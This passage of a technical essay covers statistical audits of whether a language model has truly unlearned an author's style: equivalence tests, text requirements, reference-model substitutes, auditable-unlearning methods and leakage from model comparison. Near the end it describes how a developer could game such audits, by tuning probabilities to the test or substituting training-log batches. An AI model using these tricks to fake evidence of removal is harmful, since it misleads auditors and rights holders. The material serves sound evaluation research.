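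### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose Stagg left only a few short stories, with 9,000 function words, and the standard error is 0.010. If the estimate is still 0.012, the 95% interval runs from about −0.008 to 0.032, which includes zero, so the difference between the unlearned model and the reference is not statistically significant. The best estimate is still that two thirds of the excess remains. A non-significant difference should not count as proof of removal, because a developer could make that result more likely by supplying less text.

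Unlearning researchers often reason this way. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap $D$ between the cumulative distributions of two models' scores. With $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

A model with a gap of 0.2 can pass or fail depending on the number of questions. If it has to forget two authors, there are 40 questions, $p$ is about 0.40, and it passes. With twenty authors there are 400 questions, so $p$ drops to about 0.0000002 and the model fails badly.

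Maini and colleagues describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, but it is a p-value, which doesn't measure that. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) and *Temper-Then-Tilt* interpret a high value similarly. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) more accurately describes forget quality as a measure of how detectable a difference is, not how large.

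An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the excess is at least as large as the margin unless the data rule this out. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one against an excess of 0.004 or more and one against an excess of −0.004 or less. At the 5% level, the model passes both if the 90% interval lies entirely between those limits. A model fails the second test if its developer has pushed it well past the reference.

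*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on image classifiers. The paper compared three ways of making a classifier forget one class of images, which differed only in which parameters the training could change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the forgotten class was equally recoverable after all three, within the margin. It was also about 52 percentage points more recoverable than in a retrained model. Models can therefore pass an equivalence test when all of them have failed to forget, so an auditor has to say which model is the standard.

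### How much text a pass requires

The audit in the worked example is too small to confirm that a removal worked, though it can still detect one that failed. With a standard error of 0.003, the 90% interval extends $1.645\times0.003=0.0049$ on either side of the estimate. That is more than the margin, so the unlearned model would not have passed even with an estimate of exactly zero.

Suppose the removal was perfect and the auditor wants an 80% chance of showing it. The standard error then has to satisfy

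$$\text{SE}\le\frac{0.004}{1.645+1.282}\approx0.0014.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance that the estimate is too high and a 10% chance that it is too low.

The standard error falls with the square root of the amount of text, as long as the extra text comes from more documents, not longer ones. Getting from 0.003 to 0.0014 takes about 4.8 times as much text, or roughly 480,000 function words, which is about a million words of prose. Stagg's eleven published novels total 880,000 words, at 80,000 each, so she would have to have left more unseen fiction than she published, and few authors leave that much. If the true excess were 0.001 instead of zero, still well inside the margin, the auditor would need over 600,000 function words.

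The calculation assumes that the control text grows along with Stagg's. Control text is easier to find, and adding more of it helps a little. If each contributes half of the variance, unlimited control text would cut the amount needed from Stagg to about 240,000 function words, or half a million words of prose.

The auditor could also test only a few habits, such as "upon" and "on", which give more evidence per word than "the" does. Mosteller and Wallace chose their words with one set of texts and tested them on another. The auditor would have to do the same, choosing the words with the published novels and testing them on the manuscripts. A pass would cover only those habits, not the diffuse ones.

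Another option is to double the margin to 0.008, which requires only a quarter of the text. But a model could then pass while keeping up to 44% of the original excess, compared with 22% at the agreed margin.

### Measuring again after neutral training

A model that passes the audit could still regain the style with further training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning easily restores the original behaviour of models that appear to have forgotten it. The auditor should therefore give the unlearned model and the references the same short training on text unconnected with Stagg or her imitators, and score the manuscripts again at several points during that training.

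If the unlearned model's excess rises from 0.001 to 0.010, the earlier result reflected suppression. Anything the model learns from the new text itself should also appear in the references and so cancel out.

### How an audit can go wrong

Unlearning may make the model's predictions worse on all texts. Subtracting the advantage on the controls corrects for this if the damage is similar across texts. For example, if the advantage is −0.050 on the controls and −0.038 on Stagg, the excess is still 0.012. But the excess is unreliable if unlearning has ruined the model. If a model gave every word the same probability, its excess would depend only on which texts the reference predicted better, and could be close to zero by chance. The damage would be obvious in the controls column, so the parties should agree beforehand how far the advantage on the controls can fall before the audit is void.

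A second danger is that the "unseen" text was in the training data, perhaps because a magazine printed an extract or an early proof reached a pirate site. The original model may then have memorised parts of it, and unlearning may have erased the memory without removing the style. The excess would fall sharply, and the developer would wrongly get credit for removing the style. When the original model has memorised parts of the text, its advantage tends to be concentrated in a few passages, include names and other content words, and be nearly as large as on the published novels. A search of the training data for long exact matches can confirm that the text was there.

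Differences in period and genre can cause a failure that is harder to notice. If the only unseen text is letters that Stagg wrote in her twenties, the original model might have an excess of 0.003 on it instead of 0.018. The original model would then be within the margin before any unlearning, so a pass by the unlearned model would not show that unlearning had worked. As with generated stories, the auditor should test the original model first and continue only if it clearly fails.

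The controls also need to match. If Stagg wrote her last manuscript in 2025 and the controls date from the 1990s, part of the excess may come from changes in the language. Barlow and colleagues cite evidence from forensic work that how analysts pair comparison texts can systematically shift their results, which is another reason to choose the controls first.

If the developer is making the style claim, it matters whether the reference model trained on text by Stagg's imitators. A reference that trained on fan fiction about Inspector Pell already predicts some of Stagg's habits, which makes the other models' excess look smaller. To measure this effect, the auditor could train a second reference without the imitators. Suppose it predicts Stagg worse than the first by 0.012 nats per function word, relative to the controls. The original model's excess then rises to 0.030 and the unlearned model's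 to 0.024, so four fifths of the style remains instead of two thirds.

Finally, the developer might tune the model to the test. Someone who knows the word list and the manuscripts could lower the probability of function words in prose like Stagg's until the average reaches zero. Word-by-word results would probably expose this. The auditor should also hold back some of the manuscripts for a second test, and check the model's own stories with a stylometric test that compares texts.

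### Substitutes for the reference and the probabilities

Most auditors won't have a retrained reference model. If the novels entered the training data late, the best substitute is a copy of the model saved before that point. Kandpal and colleagues used the pretrained model as their reference, and their method also allows a different language model that never trained on the author's work. But *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) found that tests of this type are highly fragile when the reference model's training data differ from the target's.

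That paper replaces the reference model with altered copies of the text, and compares the model's score for the real text with its scores for the copies. An auditor could similarly swap "upon" for "on" in Stagg's sentences and see which version the model gives a higher probability. This doesn't show which version a retrained model would give a higher probability.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) also needs no retrained model, because it tests only the audited model's outputs for statistical dependence. The test targets the influence of particular training data, so an auditor would have to adapt it to check new prose for a stylistic habit.

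If the developer won't provide probabilities, the auditor can estimate some of them by requesting many continuations of the same passage and counting how often each word comes next. Estimating a 32% preference for "upon" to within three percentage points takes about 930 continuations at each point tested in the text. That is feasible for a few distinctive habits, but not for every occurrence of a common word like "the" in a manuscript.

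| Missing item | Substitute | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | Saved copy from before the novels entered training | Later training on other texts may explain part of the excess |
| Retrained reference | Another developer's model | The controls have to absorb every other difference between the models |
| Retrained reference | Pairs of small models, trained with and without the novels | They show what size of excess to expect, but not what the audited model kept |
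| Retrained reference | The original model alone | Measures what changed, but not what remains |
| Probabilities | Repeated continuations at chosen places | Covers sharp habits only |
| Probabilities | Stories by the model, scored with a stylometric test | Can show that the style remains, but hardly that it has gone |

### Auditable unlearning

Some recent work approaches the problem from the developer's side. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a developer owes people who request deletion some evidence that it took place. Their audit statistic is the average gap between the original and unlearned models' log-probabilities:

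$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right].$$

They call a method auditable if $G$ separates the forget set from the retain set. Some of the eleven unlearning methods they tried didn't separate the two clearly. They gave these another round of training, called GapWiden, which raises $G$ on the forget set to a margin of 6 nats per token and holds it near zero on the retain set.

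This makes the evidence easy to produce, which weakens it as evidence of removal. GapWiden trains the model on the same statistic that the audit reports. The gap also measures something different from the excess. A gap of 6 nats on Stagg's published novels is a thousand times the fall of 0.006 in the worked example, but it concerns passages the developer chose to suppress. The model could have that gap and still predict her function words in a new manuscript as well as before. The formula also doesn't include a retrained model, so a large $G$ shows how far the model has moved but not whether it now behaves like a retrained one. Tiwary and colleagues treat auditability and forgetting as separate, and found that a method can suppress information well without being auditable.

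The second part of their system, GapVeil, is a worse fit for Stagg's case. The original model writes a draft answer. If $G$ is too high, the system discards the draft and has the model try again with the content words of the rejected drafts blocked. On MUSE's books, the full system raised the average separation score from 0.81 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and left performance on the retain set almost unchanged. On the news articles, retain-set performance fell from 0.57 to 0.38. But the original model still writes every answer and the system blocks only content words, so Stagg's function-word habits would largely remain. The developer would also still be serving text from a model trained on her novels.

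An older argument suggests that developers can't offer conclusive evidence from the model's parameters either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different data can produce nearly the same update to a model. A dishonest developer could therefore replace every batch in the training log that contained the forget set with one that had almost the same effect, and claim that the existing model was never trained on the forget set. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only support the claim that it ran a particular procedure, and that outsiders need to be able to inspect that procedure.

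This matters if the estate wants assurance that the developer stopped using the novels. It matters less for the style claim, which holds if the model doesn't write like Stagg, regardless of which data could have produced its parameters.

### Traces of unlearning

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model has been through unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish original models from ones that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU or NPO. It reached over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, and its traces were especially clear in the activations just before the model's final output.

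Such a trace would help the estate if it suspected that the developer had done nothing. But the trace shows only that someone ran a procedure, not that it worked. For example, a badly damaged model that still overused "upon" would probably leave an obvious trace. The trace could also count against the retraining claim, because a model that behaved exactly like a retrained one would be indistinguishable from it. The auditor would first have to check that the classifier doesn't also flag retrained references.

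*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about individual pieces of information. Even when nobody can retrieve one from a model, it may still be possible to infer that the developer deliberately removed it.

### What the comparison can leak

An audit needs both the original and the unlearned model, and access to both can expose the forgotten data. Du, Wang and Ren (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, fine-tuned three small language models to classify reviews, then used gradient ascent to make them unlearn some of the reviews. Tests based on one model's output could hardly distinguish the unlearned reviews from ones the model had never seen, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.51. Comparing the loss before and after unlearning raised the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

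Du and colleagues also partly reconstructed the unlearned text using the parameters of both models. The phrase "hide new secretions from the parental units" came back jumbled but still contained "hide", "parental" and "units". *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an extraction attack that works even on exactly retrained models, if the attacker can see the outputs of both the old and new versions.

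This poses little risk to Stagg's estate, since it's public knowledge that she wrote the novels and that the estate asked for their removal. The risk is greater for a blogger who asked a developer to remove a diary, because a comparison could reveal both that the diary was in the training data and that its author wanted it out. If the original model's parameters are already public, the developer can't take them back.

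The auditor therefore shouldn't take away copies of the models, and the developer shouldn't see the manuscripts, because it could train on them or tune the models to them. One solution is to run the scoring on a machine that neither side controls alone and release only the averages for each function word.
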